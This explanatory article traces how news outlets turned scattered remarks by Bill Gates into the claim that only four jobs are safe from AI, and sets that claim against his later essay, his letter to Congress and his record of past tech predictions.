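# Bill Gates and the claim that only four jobs are safe from AI

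## What did the reports of July 2026 say?

In the summer of 2026, news sites in several languages reported that Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, thinks only four kinds of worker are safe from artificial intelligence (AI): programmers, biologists, energy experts and professional athletes. The word "only" implies that most other jobs will not last. Journalists appear to have put the list together from remarks Gates made on separate occasions, so it is fairer to call it "the reported list" than "Gates's list".

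### The headline and the text under it

One version of the claim appeared in early July in Tom's Guide, a consumer-technology site, under the title *Bill Gates says only four jobs are safe from AI*. The article, by the site's AI editor, Amanda Caswell, is much softer than its headline. She wrote that Gates had "suggested" that AI will "eventually" automate most jobs and leave a handful of careers, "including" the four, as "relatively safe".

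Those words make the claim harder to disprove. Biologists would still be relatively safe if biology lost a fifth of its posts while most occupations lost half. "Including" allows for other safe jobs. "Eventually" sets no date, so employment figures from 2026 or 2030 couldn't settle the matter. By the end of the article, however, Caswell treated the list as complete, referring to "the other three" safe careers and pointing everybody else to a career calculator. She gave no reasons for any of the four, and spent most of the piece on seven older predictions by Gates that she judged wrong, late or only partly right.

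Other outlets varied in how firmly they stated the claim. Bored Panda had run almost the same headline in June, with *Bill Gates Says Only 4 Jobs Are Safe From AI* (2026). On 2 July, TechNews published a Taiwanese article, *比爾·蓋茲預言十年內 AI 取代大部分工作，只有四種職業留下* (2026), whose headline adds a deadline to the forecast, with AI replacing most work within ten years and only four occupations remaining. By the autumn, some writers were more careful. In *Programmierung, Biologie, Energie und Sport*, Bossel (2026) wrote in the Swiss newspaper Blick that Gates expects people to stay in demand "above all" in four fields. In Ukraine, InternetUA warned readers of *Білл Гейтс назвав чотири професійні сфери, які можуть встояти перед розвитком ШІ* (2026) not to take the list as a guarantee.

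Several different claims circulate under Gates's name. The ten-year version is the easiest to test and probably the least defensible. The version with all of Caswell's hedges is hard to refute but gives worried readers very little to act on.

### The reasons for each job

Most of the reasons come from reports on an earlier version of the list, which had three jobs and did not include athletes. Reporters mostly paraphrased Gates and rarely quoted him directly.

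*Bill Gates says just three jobs will survive AI takeover* (Nair, 2026), on the British entertainment site LADbible, gives the fullest account of why programmers would be safe. It says that AI can write code but lacks the precision that complex software demands, so people must find and correct the errors and keep improving the AI itself. The Express Tribune, a Pakistani newspaper, puts more weight on supervision, saying that programmers build, oversee and adapt the systems that are changing every other industry. *Bill Gates just predicted the death of every job thanks to AI*, a 2025 Tom's Guide piece by Scott Younker, is closer to Gates's own words and draws on an interview with the news site Axios. In the interview, Gates argued that coders have to understand the layers underneath an AI system to know whether it is working properly or being "crazy stupid". He compared this to asking whether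 anyone should learn to multiply when computers do it so well.

Schools still teach multiplication for good reason, but hardly anyone earns a living by multiplying. Comparing coding to multiplication is therefore a much better argument for understanding code than for expecting a salary for writing it.

Biologists are on the list because, in Nair's account, AI can analyse data and diagnose illness but cannot come up with new concepts or hypotheses. eWeek's *Bill Gates Predicts AI Will Replace Many Doctors, Teachers Within 10 Years* (2025) gives the same reason in a single line. Younker questioned why biologists were singled out. If forming hypotheses protects a biologist, it should also protect a chemist or a geologist, and more than four jobs would be safe. InternetUA gave a somewhat different reason, that people must set the research question, carry out the experiments and interpret the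 results. Carrying out experiments is partly manual work, which a machine might be unable to do even if it were excellent at forming hypotheses.

Nair's case for energy experts was that the sector is too large and complex for technology to run alone, whether the energy comes from oil, nuclear power or renewables. AI helps with analysis and efficiency, while people make the decisions, especially in a crisis. eWeek also cited the need for long-term strategy, and The Express Tribune cited the unpredictable demands of a changing climate.

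It isn't clear who belongs to this group. Depending on the report, they are energy "experts", "professionals" or "workers". Relatively few people in the industry work on crisis management or strategy. People who read meters or send out electricity bills also work in energy, and the argument gives no reason to think their jobs are safe.

Athletes were the last addition to the list. On 25 June, Okemwa (2026) wrote in *Bill Gates says AI may replace a lot of jobs*, on the site Windows Central, that Gates "may have" identified a fourth safe profession, based on a remark on the American talk show *The Tonight Show*. The Express Tribune quoted the remark, "we won't want to watch computers play baseball", and described it as a joke.

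Joke or not, the case for athletes depends on what spectators want, so a robot that threw better than any human pitcher would not weaken it. The case for programmers, biologists and energy experts depends on things that AI supposedly cannot do, and it gets weaker with every model that can do them. eWeek accordingly called these three jobs safe "at least for now", and Creative Bloq's *Bill Gates says only 3 jobs will be safe from AI* contains a similar "for now".

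### Why people listen to Gates, and what he stands to gain

Gates was chief executive of Microsoft, left its board in 2020 and now chairs the Gates Foundation, his philanthropic organisation. Caswell credits him with foreseeing digital assistants, online payments and remote work years before they were common. In 2022, OpenAI's leaders visited him at home and showed him a forerunner of ChatGPT, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Bill Gates warns AI is more dangerous than Big Tech will admit* (2026). In that article, which is based on a New York Times interview, Gates presents himself as an industry insider who no longer has a company's profits to protect. He concedes that he might be a flawed messenger because of his wealth and his history as an aggressive chief executive whose company a federal court found in 2000 to have abused its monopoly.

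In *The choices we make about AI now are critical*, an essay published on his website in August, Gates (2026) acknowledged that he retains deep financial ties to technology companies, as CTV News reported. He said the profits from his investments will go to the foundation, which intends to spend its remaining US$200 billion or so within twenty years. Business Today's *Optimism with caveats* (2026) put his personal fortune at an estimated $118 billion, virtually all of which he has pledged to give away by 2045.

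It is hard to know which way these ties would bias a forecast about jobs. Gates told The New York Times that technology executives urge one another to keep quiet about the dangers of AI, because such talk makes it harder to raise the next trillion dollars. If the executives are right, his warnings work against his own investments. But saying that AI will soon do most human work can also help sell AI. The disclosure is relevant, but it doesn't justify adjusting his forecasts by any particular amount.

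### Tasks, jobs and exposure

Much of the confusion about AI and work comes from a few words that people use loosely. The example of a dental receptionist is enough to clarify them.

A task is one piece of work within a job, such as booking an appointment, taking a payment, or calming a frightened child in the waiting room. The job is the whole set of tasks the practice pays one person to do. Automation happens when a machine does a task that a person did before, as when the practice puts its calendar online and patients book for themselves. Augmentation happens when a machine helps a person do a task faster or better, as when an AI system drafts the letters to patients and the receptionist corrects and sends them.

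Exposure is the share of a job's tasks that AI could do or speed up. If a receptionist at a medical practice has ten tasks and AI could do or speed up six of them, the job's exposure is 60 per cent. That figure does not predict what will happen to the job. The practice might dismiss the receptionist, make the job half-time, or keep the same hours so that the receptionist has more time for patients. The outcome depends on what the practice needs and can afford, which exposure does not measure.

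Several of the reports on Gates also mention a 2025 study in which Microsoft researchers measured how far the work of various occupations overlaps with what AI can do. Nair listed overlaps of 98 per cent for interpreters and translators, 91 per cent for historians and for mathematicians, and 81 per cent for journalists, and presented these as the jobs "most at risk". Okemwa went further and wrote of a risk of "extinction". These reports misread the study. Kiran Tomlinson, a senior researcher at Microsoft, had told Sky News that it was about which kinds of job can make productive use of AI chatbots, not about replacing those jobs. An overlap of 98 per cent could mean that translators have a very useful new tool, or that they are about to lose their living.

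Because of this mistake, Okemwa's article contradicts itself, claiming that coders will survive the AI revolution but that web developers, who are coders, face extinction. The contradiction disappears when "exposure" is understood correctly, since a web developer could use AI for most tasks and still have a job.

Insiders also shift between predicting automation and predicting augmentation. eWeek noted that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, called AI fundamentally "labor replacing" in his book *The Coming Wave*. Okemwa reported that Suleyman later had to explain another statement, that AI would eliminate white-collar jobs in under 18 months. Suleyman said he had meant that AI would augment dull and repetitive tasks. The two readings support opposite decisions for an office worker considering retraining.

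### Four meanings of "safe"

"Safe" is the vaguest word in the headline. It can mean at least four things:

- The occupation survives. Some people still earn a living at it, however few.
- The number of jobs holds up. Roughly as many people do the work as before.
- Pay holds up. Those who do the work can still live on it about as well as they used to.
- A newcomer can still get in. Employers go on hiring and training beginners.

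An occupation can quite easily survive, and its pay can rise, while the number of jobs in it falls. Suppose a chain of dental practices employs ten receptionists and brings in online booking and an AI system that answers the phone. It dismisses nobody, but two receptionists leave each year and the chain stops replacing them. After three years, four are left. They deal with the difficult patients and the billing disputes, and the chain pays them more than before because this work is harder. Each of the four would probably say the job is safe, even though the number of jobs has fallen by 60 per cent and the chain has hired no school-leavers for three years.

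Something like this may already be happening. In *Guest essay*, an abridged version of his August text, Gates wrote that after generative AI (which produces text, images or code, as ChatGPT does) came into wide use, employment fell significantly among young workers in the jobs most vulnerable to replacement, but not among their older colleagues. These jobs were safe, at least so far, for the older workers but not for graduates applying for a first post, and an average over the whole occupation could hide the difference.

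The reasons given in the press reports almost all concern whether an occupation will survive, rather than how many people it will employ. If people must check the code that AI writes, there will still be programmers, but perhaps only two reviewing code where ten used to write it. If a power grid needs human judgement in an emergency, somebody has to sit in the control room, but the rest of the company's workforce could still shrink. Athletes are the extreme case. Spectators' preference for human players may well keep professional baseball going, but teams had few places even before AI, and most people who try for one fail. The most secure of the four occupations is therefore also one of the hardest to enter, which limits the headline's value as career advice for teenagers.

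## Did Gates say that only four jobs are safe?

Gates probably did not say that only four jobs are safe. He did say that people won't want to watch computers play baseball, and he argued that learning to code is still worthwhile. But none of the reports can be traced to a statement in which he calls biologists or energy experts safe from AI, and headline writers seem to have added the word "only". Three of the four jobs had also appeared in print ten months before the television interview that some journalists name as the source.

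### What Gates told Jimmy Fallon

In early February 2025 Gates went on *The Tonight Show* to promote his memoir, *Source Code*. The host, Jimmy Fallon, asked whether people would still be needed once AI had spread. "Not for most things," Gates replied, according to Windows Central's *Bill Gates says AI will replace humans "for most things"*. Laptop Mag's *Bill Gates says humans will not be needed for "most things"* has the fullest quotation of what he said next. Gates said people would decide, and gave an example: "We won't want to watch computers play baseball." There would be "some things that we reserve for ourselves", but making things, moving things and growing food would over time become "basically solved problems".

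Baseball is the only thing he names there that people would keep, and he offers it as one example of a larger group. You could add chess or preaching to that group without contradicting him. That makes the exchange a poor source for a list of four, let alone for "only". (The idea of reserving things for people returned in August 2026 as his "Human Reserved" proposal, the subject of Axios' *Bill Gates wants to keep some jobs off-limits to AI* (2026).)

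Yet Singh, in *Will AI take over jobs?*, a March 2025 article in the Indian newspaper Business Standard, wrote that Gates identified coders, energy experts and biologists in this interview. The published quotations don't support that. They cover only part of the conversation, which ran just over ten minutes, so he could conceivably have mentioned the three jobs elsewhere in it. But several reporters quoted the AI passage at length, and none mentioned such a list.

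One of them was Fore (2025), who wrote *Bill Gates says a 2-day work week is coming* for the business magazine Fortune. The article had a heading about the two professions that Gates supposedly expects AI to replace, doctors and teachers, but the only safe one it named was professional baseball. A list of safe jobs would have been the most newsworthy part of the interview, so it is hard to believe that Fore, Laptop Mag and Windows Central all missed it.

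The broadcast also explains the ten-year deadline in some headlines. Gates said that intelligence would become free "over the next decade", and his examples were medical advice and tutoring. For manufacturing, transport and farming he said only "over time". By 27 March, Business Today (2025) had combined the decade with "for most things", reporting that people would become unnecessary for most things within ten years. Fore's headline similarly changed his remark about the working week, since Gates had only asked whether people should "just work like 2 or 3 days a week".

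### What he told Axios about learning to code

Gates made the multiplication remark on the same publicity tour, in a conversation about education reported in Axios' *Bill Gates says coding matters, even in an AI world* on 3 February 2025. He argued that anyone who wants to understand numbers has to play around with them, even if a computer does the sums. He felt sorry for programmers without a mathematical background. Knowing the "innards" of an AI system, he said, helps a person understand why it is sometimes brilliant and sometimes "crazy stupid". Much of the remaining conversation was about schools, including how teachers could grade a pupil's session with a chatbot instead of the finished essay.

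Gates also qualified his argument, saying that if AI ever became "infinitely smart", it would be "utterly confusing what you should do".

Gates does not predict in the Axios article that employers will go on needing programmers. But Okemwa cited Axios for roughly that claim in Windows Central's *Bill Gates claims three professions will remain indispensable (for now)*, writing that Gates considers people essential for correcting errors, refining algorithms and advancing AI. Younker used nearly the same words in Tom's Guide. The Axios article contains nothing about correcting errors or refining algorithms. Within about two months, reporters had turned advice about what to learn into a forecast about employment. They had also dropped the caveat about much smarter AI, which matters far more to a forecast than to such advice.

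### A list older than the broadcast

Neither interview accounts for biologists or energy experts. The closest match in Gates's own words is career advice from 2017.

In January 2017, Gates spoke at Columbia University with the investor Warren Buffett. In answer to a student's question, he named three areas where he might start a career today, beginning with AI (Fortune, 2017). He saw only a limited chance of ending up in the computer industry again, and he probably wouldn't be writing operating software. In May he repeated the advice to new graduates in a series of tweets, calling AI, energy and biosciences "promising fields where you can make a huge impact" (Hincks, 2017, *Bill Gates Advises College Graduates on Today's Most Promising Careers*).

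These are the three fields of the later list, but Gates recommended them for their impact. He didn't call them safe from AI, which would have been odd, since AI was one of the three. Energy and biology make much more sense as fields where a talented graduate could do the most good than as a list of jobs safe from automation, where one might expect plumbers or nurses.

Seven years later, on 16 April 2024, the Indonesian magazine Tempo described the same fields as safe from AI. Its article, *Bill Gates Spills 3 Jobs That Will Be Safe from AI Takeover*, lists the three "immune" areas as alternative energy, health bioscience and AI development. The article has no direct quotation from Gates and names no interview. It credits Antara, Indonesia's national news agency, and Marca, a Spanish sports newspaper.

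Under a heading about the jobs that Gates considers safe, the Argentine daily El Cronista drew on his 2017 advice to graduates, which he had published in the online magazine Mic and on his blog. In another article, El Cronista reported that Gates had written on his blog that he would choose programming, biology or energy if he were picking a career today. That looks like the 2017 advice with "AI" changed to "programming". The advice is a likely origin for the list as a whole, but this is not established. Marca or another outlet may have made the same connection before Tempo did, but no source documents it.

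A better record comes from Oprah Winfrey's September 2024 television special on AI, where Gates was asked directly which jobs would last. According to SHRM, an American association for human resources professionals, he found it hard to predict but pointed to work that depends on creativity, empathy and contact with other people. SHRM gave social workers, therapists and educators as examples. Gates added, "Even then, I can't guarantee that software won't eventually get good at that." SHRM's account does not mention programmers, biologists or energy experts, although Tempo had credited Gates five months earlier with picking their fields.

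### How "three" became "only three"

The word "only" was in use by January 2025. NTUC Phl's *Only three jobs will survive AI* (2025), on a Philippine trade union site, reposts an article dated 9 January. It places Gates at an unnamed "recent tech conference" and lists energy, biology and programming AI systems. *The Future of Work According to Bill Gates*, online by 10 January, lists the same three fields but places Gates in an unnamed "recent interview".

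The quotations in these articles give some reason for suspicion. The union's version says that people who master digital skills "will have better employment opportunities". *The Future of Work* says they "will have better job prospects". By 11 February, the Indian site OdishaBytes was saying they would be "ahead". These look like three versions of one sentence, perhaps because it was translated, and a reader can't tell which one Gates said, if any. In any case, the sentence is about skills. The two January articles also have a line in quotation marks at the top saying that only three fields will hold up, but the main text of all three articles only paraphrases that claim.

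The wording of the list changed along the way:

| Date | Source | AI | Biology | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2017 | Gates's tweet, in Hincks | AI | biosciences | energy |
| April 2024 | Tempo | AI development | health bioscience | alternative energy |
| January 2025 | NTUC Phl | AI system programming | biology | energy |
| March 2025 | Singh | coders | biologists | energy experts |

The first column of jobs changed most. Someone who maintains payroll software for a bank is a coder but doesn't work in AI development, so even if Gates had called AI development safe, that person would learn very little about whether their own job is safe.

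The story became popular in the last week of March 2025, when reporters linked the three jobs to the Fallon interview, by then well over a month old. On 27 March, the day of Singh's article, Deccan Herald's *Coding, energy, and biology jobs to survive AI revolution, predicts Bill Gates* relayed the list from the Economic Times, another Indian newspaper. It also mentioned a conversation between Gates and the Harvard professor Arthur Brooks about "free intelligence", but took the reasons for the three jobs from the Economic Times. Nair cited the same newspaper a year later. The list can't have originated in the Economic Times that week, because Tempo had published it eleven months earlier.

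Other journalists drew quite different lists from Gates that week. Sharma (2025), in *5 Jobs AI Can't Replace According to Bill Gates*, listed five safe jobs and introduced them with the Fallon interview. In Argentina, La Nación's *Las profesiones que estarían llegando a su fin, según Bill Gates* included programming among the professions that might be coming to an end, along with medicine, law and teaching. Within two days, readers could find reports that Gates thought programmers were safe and reports that he thought their profession might be ending, which suggests he had not made a clear statement about them.

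A direct quotation about biologists appeared in May in The Express Tribune's *Bill Gates reveals which careers AI can't replace* (2025). Gates calls forming hypotheses and making conceptual breakthroughs "still a deeply human endeavour", but the newspaper did not name an interview as its source. A day later, Nation Thailand's *Gates Backs Biologists, Energy Experts, and Programmers Against AI Takeover* (2025) attributed the list to a conversation with the Indian Express, but gave only "according to reports" as the source for his argument about biologists.

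That conversation may have taken place, but the quotation closely resembles a paraphrase Singh wrote in March, that AI cannot formulate groundbreaking hypotheses. Somebody may have put quotation marks around the idea. Even a genuine interview from May 2025 couldn't be the source of a list from April 2024.

### From a baseball joke to a fourth job

Athletes joined the list gradually. Gates had talked about what people would want to watch. In March 2025, Business Today reported that people probably wouldn't want machines to replace athletes, and Fore wrote that humans would reserve some "jobs", such as playing professional baseball. Neither added athletes to the three safe professions, but The Express Tribune did in May, calling them a "fourth example".

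Okemwa's articles show the change most clearly because he covered the story more than once. In his 2025 article on the three professions, he wrote that Gates had "jokingly" mentioned baseball, and he kept the number at three. In his June 2026 article, he credited the LADbible Group and wrote that Gates may have "just" identified the fourth, although Gates had made the baseball remark about sixteen months earlier. In the same article, Okemwa dated Gates's prediction that AI will replace humans "for most things" to 2025, apparently without recognising that it came from the same exchange as the baseball remark.

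A week later, the story also appeared in Chinese, in a TechNews article written by the Hong Kong site Unwire HK. The article said that Gates had "recently" given the interview to Fallon and had named the other three occupations earlier. A reader in July 2026 would reasonably have thought he was describing the AI systems of 2026, but he was talking about the much weaker ones of early 2025.

The other articles repeating the claim in 2026 appeared between March, when Nair's three-job article came out, and October, when Bossel's ran in Blick, although Gates had by then published his own long essay on AI and work.

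### A verdict on each job

- Programmers: paraphrased. Gates is on record recommending that people learn mathematics and coding so that they understand AI. The forecast that programmers will keep their jobs comes from reporters. El Cronista does have him saying that AI-written code still needs guidance and correction, but it doesn't identify the blog post.
- Biologists: untraced. He recommended the biosciences to graduates in 2017, for their impact. The Express Tribune's quotation has no known occasion.
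- Energy experts: untraced. He recommended energy in the same tweet. The reports don't contain even a doubtful quotation from him about why energy workers in particular would be safe.
- Athletes: quoted, up to a point. The baseball remark is real, but it was a joke about what people would choose to watch, and he said nothing about how many athletes would earn a living.

Gates gives many interviews, and he may have said something closer to the reported list in one of them. The word "only" is harder to defend. The two January articles put it in quotation marks at the top, as if he had said it, but neither gives an occasion. *Three Jobs*, an anonymous web page, attributes to him a polished sentence beginning "Only three fields will require", which it dates to 2025, again without an occasion. The sentence sounds nothing like the way he spoke to Fallon, and it leaves out the athletes. On the record,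 Gates told Fallon that people would keep "some things" for themselves, and he told Winfrey's audience that he couldn't guarantee the safety of even the most human kinds of work.

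## What does Gates say about jobs now?

Gates now says that AI will eliminate many jobs for good, and he expects software engineering to be among the first kinds of work to suffer. He argued this in an essay on 26 August 2026, about two months after the reported list of four jobs began to circulate, and repeated much of the argument to Congress in December. His view on programmers contradicts the list. He has said almost nothing about whether biologists, energy workers or athletes will keep their jobs.

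### From office helper to lost jobs

In March 2023, Gates saw AI chiefly as a helper for office workers. Bove (2023) reported in *Bill Gates says that the A.I. revolution means...* that Gates expected some changes at work, but perhaps nothing as dramatic as many writers, translators and customer service workers feared. The same day, Fortune (2023) reported his view that artificial general intelligence, software that can learn any task or subject, might be a decade or even "a century" away.

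By February 2025 he was telling Jimmy Fallon that people would not be needed "for most things", a far bolder forecast, but he still presented it as good news. SlashGear's *You've Been Warned* quotes him from an interview with the Indian Express that year: "We weren't born to do jobs." The interview shows that Gates did speak to the newspaper to which Nation Thailand traced the list of three safe jobs, but these remarks are about free time, not biologists. Coacci (2025) reported that in a CNN interview that summer, he said higher productivity could give people smaller school classes or longer holidays. He thought AI could already take over telephone sales. He was more guarded about coding, according to Windows Central's *Bill Gates on AI's Impact*.

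In his January 2026 annual letter, "Optimism with Footnotes" (printed in full in Fortune, 2026), Gates named employment as one of his worries. Pringle (2026) quoted him as saying that AI had already begun to affect the job market and would affect it more over the next five years. He said the change might take longer than he expected, but he still wanted governments to spend 2026 preparing for it. Seven months later he wrote that "many jobs will disappear forever."

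In early 2025, Gates already expected AI to do most things. Since then, his view of how powerful AI is has changed less than his views on how soon this will happen and what will happen to the people AI replaces. When he talked about longer holidays in 2025, he didn't say who would pay for them. In the August essay, he describes employment as the way most people pay for the basics of life, and as a key source of dignity and social connection. The worry wasn't entirely new, though. GeekWire, a technology news site, pointed out that he first suggested taxing robots nine years before the essay.

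### The argument of the August essay

Gates wrote the essay partly to answer people who expect AI to work out like earlier technologies. They usually cite American workers who left farms for offices. Gates replies that this shift took several generations, and that the new jobs needed human thinking, which no machine of the time could do. AI can substitute for that thinking, so it now threatens the kind of work that people moved into last time.

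AI still makes mistakes, but Gates thinks researchers are quickly fixing this by building models that check their own work. He concedes that not long ago AI couldn't solve a simple Sudoku or count the R's in "strawberry".

He then argues that the change will be broad and fast. CBS News' *Bill Gates issues stark warning about AI's impact on American jobs* (2026) quotes his list of affected fields: law, customer service, medicine, software and manufacturing. He expects AI to hit them "over the course of a decade rather than a few generations". Part of the reason is that AI runs on devices people already own. They also don't have to learn to operate it as they did with earlier computer systems, according to the summary of the essay in the trade magazine RCPmag (2026). Robots are further behind, but Gates thinks that by the end of the decade they will begin to compete for some physical tasks,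 such as those in construction and hospitality.

Gates told The New York Times that AI would leave little room for one industry to take in the "refugees" who lose their jobs in another, according to a paraphrase reprinted by The Philadelphia Inquirer. For the same reason, he thinks retraining alone won't be enough, Axios reported. He does expect some new jobs, but says most of them will require skills that take many years to learn, while the losses will fall mainly on entry- and mid-level workers.

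Gates compares AI's effect on jobs with the Great Depression, when unemployment in the United States reached roughly 25 per cent. He says AI may not push it that high. But he argues that the jobs lost in the 1930s eventually came back as demand and investment recovered, while an economic upswing won't bring back work that a machine does more cheaply.

Gates's claim that displaced workers will have nowhere to go is probably the weakest part of his argument. By his own dates, robots will only start to compete for work on building sites and in hotels around 2030, so for several years AI will affect office jobs much more than manual ones. In principle, some office workers could move into manual work during that time. Gates would presumably answer that people can't switch so easily. He writes that you can't send a 55-year-old construction worker to an elder care facility and expect him to find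 the work fulfilling, and the same is true of sending a 55-year-old paralegal to a building site. That is a good point, but it shows that switching is hard, not that there are no jobs to switch to. Governments can do a lot more to help people switch jobs than they can about a lack of jobs.

His forecast is also conditional, since he says there will be "far fewer" jobs than today if governments do not adopt the right policies. Continued high employment would clearly count against him only if governments had not adopted those policies. If they had, he could say that the warning worked.

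Gates also expects AI's effect on jobs to vary by country. He told GeekWire that job losses would reach rich countries first. In the countries where his foundation works, doctors, teachers and farm advisers are scarce, and he expects AI to fill those gaps. A single worldwide list of safe jobs does not account for this difference.

### What Claude Code changed

Gates told The New York Times in August that technology had stunned him three times, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. The first was in 1980, when he saw a graphical user interface, with its windows and icons. The second was OpenAI's demonstration at his house in 2022, and the third was in 2026, when he looked closely at Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic. He said that coding is the subject he knows best and that these systems are now "in a meaningful sense better than I am".

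According to the translated transcript on the Russian site InoSMI, Gates told Ezra Klein, who hosts a New York Times podcast, that Anthropic's models had become extremely good at programming in late 2025, and that he saw they were as good as he was. He called programming his most developed skill and said he had been obsessed with it from the age of 13 to 24. Klein also played him a 1995 clip in which Gates told the talk-show host David Letterman that getting computers to think was a very hard problem on which there had been practically no progress.

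For the 2022 demonstration, Gates had challenged OpenAI to build a system that could read a biology textbook and earn the top mark in an Advanced Placement exam, a university-level test for American school pupils. It did so almost without error, and also answered questions he had made up. That impressed him a great deal, but passing a school exam does not show that a system can do a biologist's job. With Claude Code, he was comparing the machine with himself at work he had once done for a living, which may be why it affected his view of employment so much.

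What Gates says is weak evidence about programmers in general, because he is one person and, by his own account, his obsessive years ended at 24. A company that wants to know whether it can do without half its programmers would learn more from a trial on its own software. But his words are quite good evidence of what he believes. He could still give his 2025 advice to learn coding, but it would be hard to present him as someone who thinks AI isn't good enough to threaten programmers.

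### The interview with Ezra Klein

The Ezra Klein Show released *Bill Gates's Blunt Warning on A.I* (2026) on 29 September. According to the programme's description, Gates expects mass job loss "unless the government acts".

The clearest summary of what Gates said about particular occupations is Hole (2026), *Ingen jobber er trygge*, a Norwegian article for the news site ABC Nyheter. It reports that Gates thinks AI is now reliable enough to compete with people at programming. He expects accounting, legal work, telephone sales and customer support to follow in the next few years. He also said he doesn't understand the thinking of people who expect the total number of jobs to rise.

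Reliability determines whether a person has to stay involved. If an AI system gets one invoice in ten wrong, an accountant must check all of them, and the firm saves little. If it gets one in ten thousand wrong, the firm may accept the errors. On this view, a job can look secure for years while the error rate falls, then quickly become vulnerable.

Gates also doubted that the need for human contact would protect health workers, saying that he would prefer a call from an AI health service. This is a change from 2024, when he said on Oprah Winfrey's programme that empathy and contact with people were most likely to last, though he guaranteed nothing. His own preference doesn't prove much, however, because most patients are unlike Gates, who told GeekWire that he sits up at three in the morning asking chatbots about sodium batteries.

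The title of Hole's article means "No jobs are safe", which goes further than any of these remarks about particular occupations. Oddly, a headline about Gates four months earlier said that four jobs were safe.

Hole also reports that Gates thinks AI has so far created more jobs than it has removed, which most of the alarming headlines leave out. Current employment figures therefore can't confirm his forecast, because he is predicting a reversal that he doesn't think has happened yet. His view that AI has added jobs so far is in some tension with what he told GeekWire a month earlier, that the industry was "in the process of crossing" every one of its old warning lines, including wiping out large numbers of jobs. Perhaps he meant that the crossing had only just begun.

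### The letter to Congress

On 4 December, Gates published an open letter with seven steps for the new Congress to take in its first 100 days, including preparing for job losses. Marsano (2026), in *Bill Gates hands Congress 7-step AI plan*, reported that Gates wants federal money to track the jobs that AI removes, to retrain workers and to support them on a large scale. Gates describes AI's effect on jobs so far as relatively small, but says that if Congress waits until it is much larger, "it will be too late".

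*My open letter to Congress about AI* repeats much of the August essay, but in the letter Gates is a little softer about how long the losses will last and a little stronger about what AI will be able to do.

| Subject | August essay | December letter |
|---|---|---|
| Job losses | "Many jobs will disappear forever" | "Many jobs will disappear, some permanently" |
| Where AI will soon be substantially better than people | "many tasks" | "most tasks" |
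| His feelings about the speed of AI | "more complicated" | "different" |

"Some permanently" is a noticeably weaker forecast than "forever". It implies that other jobs will come back, or that people will find new ones, which seemed unlikely under the August argument. But a difference in single words is weak evidence of a change in his view, and the letter to politicians may simply have gone through more drafts.

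The press exaggerated this forecast too. In *Bill Gates wants new Congress to make AI a top priority*, Fried (2026) wrote that Gates had pointed to the scale of government action during the Great Depression and the COVID pandemic. Axios's one-line description of her article turned this into a warning of "Depression-scale job losses". Gates had written in August that unemployment may not reach 1930s levels.

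In the letter, Gates also asks Congress to make tax law favour employing people over automation, a request Stan (2026) put in her headline, *Bill Gates wants Congress to vet AI models and favour hiring people*. The request suggests that he doesn't expect the market to look after most workers.

### The reported list, job by job

Gates disagrees with the list about programmers. Okemwa counted coders among the safe professions in June, and Tom's Guide did the same in July. Gates had already seen AI match his own programming by then, though he hadn't yet spoken about it in the interviews described here. He has since named software engineering among the first kinds of work to lose jobs.

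The list is partly right about programmers. In the essay, Gates says that software engineering will lose fewer jobs than other fields, because people will want more software as it gets cheaper. Suppose a company has ten programmers, and AI lets each of them do three times as much. If customers want no more software than before, the company needs only three or four programmers. If lower prices lead customers to order twice as much, it needs about seven, so three people lose their jobs instead of six or seven. Gates adds that this holds only as long as people remain better at some tasks, such as design. Since he told Congress that there is "no limit" to how much better AI can become, he presumably doesn't expect that to last forever.

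Gates doesn't appear to have said in any of these statements whether biologists will keep their jobs. When he talks about biology, he mostly talks about danger. He told GeekWire that governments should monitor any AI model that can design new molecules, because somebody could use it to create a disease. Designing a molecule that has never existed is creative work by most standards, so his remark weakens the usual reason for putting biologists on the list, which is that AI can't come up with anything new. But designing molecules is only part of what biologists do, so the remark doesn't show that their jobs are at risk.

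Gates doesn't mention energy experts in his recent forecasts. He does say that the disruption "will not be confined to a handful of industries or occupations", which would include energy companies. These companies employ accountants and customer support staff, whose work he expects AI to take on within a few years. Construction crews build their power stations, and he expects robots to start competing in construction by about 2030. None of these forecasts directly covers the engineers who keep the grid running.

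Gates doesn't seem to have mentioned athletes again either. The nearest thing is his "Human Reserved" proposal, under which a society would leave some work to people even when machines could do it. His suggestions include childcare, jury service, care of the sick and, in the letter to Congress, teaching. None of these is on the reported list, and reporters in 2025 said he expected AI to replace teachers. He wants governments to protect these jobs because he thinks employers will otherwise be able to hand them to machines, so he isn't calling them safe.

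## How well have Gates's predictions held up?

Gates has often been right about what people would do with computers but wrong about when. Tom's Guide criticized seven of his predictions. Four had a real deadline at some point, and none of those four came true in time. The other three were hopes, or opinions he didn't quite hold. He has underestimated AI more often than he has overestimated it. Nobody can calculate his success rate from these examples, because journalists picked them and Gates almost never said how confident he was.

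### The seven predictions

Caswell gave few quotations or dates. The table compares her verdicts with the closest thing Gates is known to have said.

| Prediction | Closest statement by Gates | Deadline | Caswell's verdict | Fairer verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | It "will be solved" (2004) | January 2006 | Wrong | Wrong |
| Tablet PCs | Most popular form of PC sold in America (2001) | November 2006 | Right idea, wrong product | Wrong |
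| Windows phones | Hopes of gaining market share (2005) | None | Wrong | Not a forecast |
| Passwords | Companies should and can give them up (2006) | 2009 or 2010 | Right, wrong timeline | Wrong on the date |
| Speech recognition | More searches by voice than by keyboard (2008) | 2013 | Too early | Wrong on the date |
| Paperless office | Paper will be with us "indefinitely" (1995) | None | Partly right | Not his view |
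| PC at the centre of digital life | A pocket-sized "wallet PC" (1995) | None | Wrong | Mostly right |

Gates made the spam forecast at Davos in January 2004. "Two years from now, spam will be solved," he said, according to CBS News' *Gates: Spam To Be Canned By 2006*. He said senders could be required to complete a puzzle that only a human could solve, or their computers could be required to do a small calculation for each message, which would be impractical for anyone sending millions. He preferred a third method, a fee that the recipient could waive, and expected it to dominate in the long run. The fee never caught on, so he was wrong about the method as well as the date.

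How wrong Gates was about spam itself depends on what "solved" means. A Microsoft spokesman set a lower standard, telling Datamation that within a couple of years spam would be "almost an afterthought". When the deadline came, a security executive told CRN, in *Bill Gates' Spam Prediction Misses Target*, that anyone who looked in an inbox could see the forecast had failed. Gates said in *Microsoft's Security Vision and Strategy* (2006), a speech to the RSA security conference, that over 90 per cent of users found spam significantly down, but he conceded that it hadn't gone. A blogger called Merill argued in *Bill Gates was right about spam* (2008) that the problem was over, citing a month in which Google's Gmail caught 19,326 spam messages and let none through. By that definition, Gates's prediction came true perhaps two years late, through a competitor's work.

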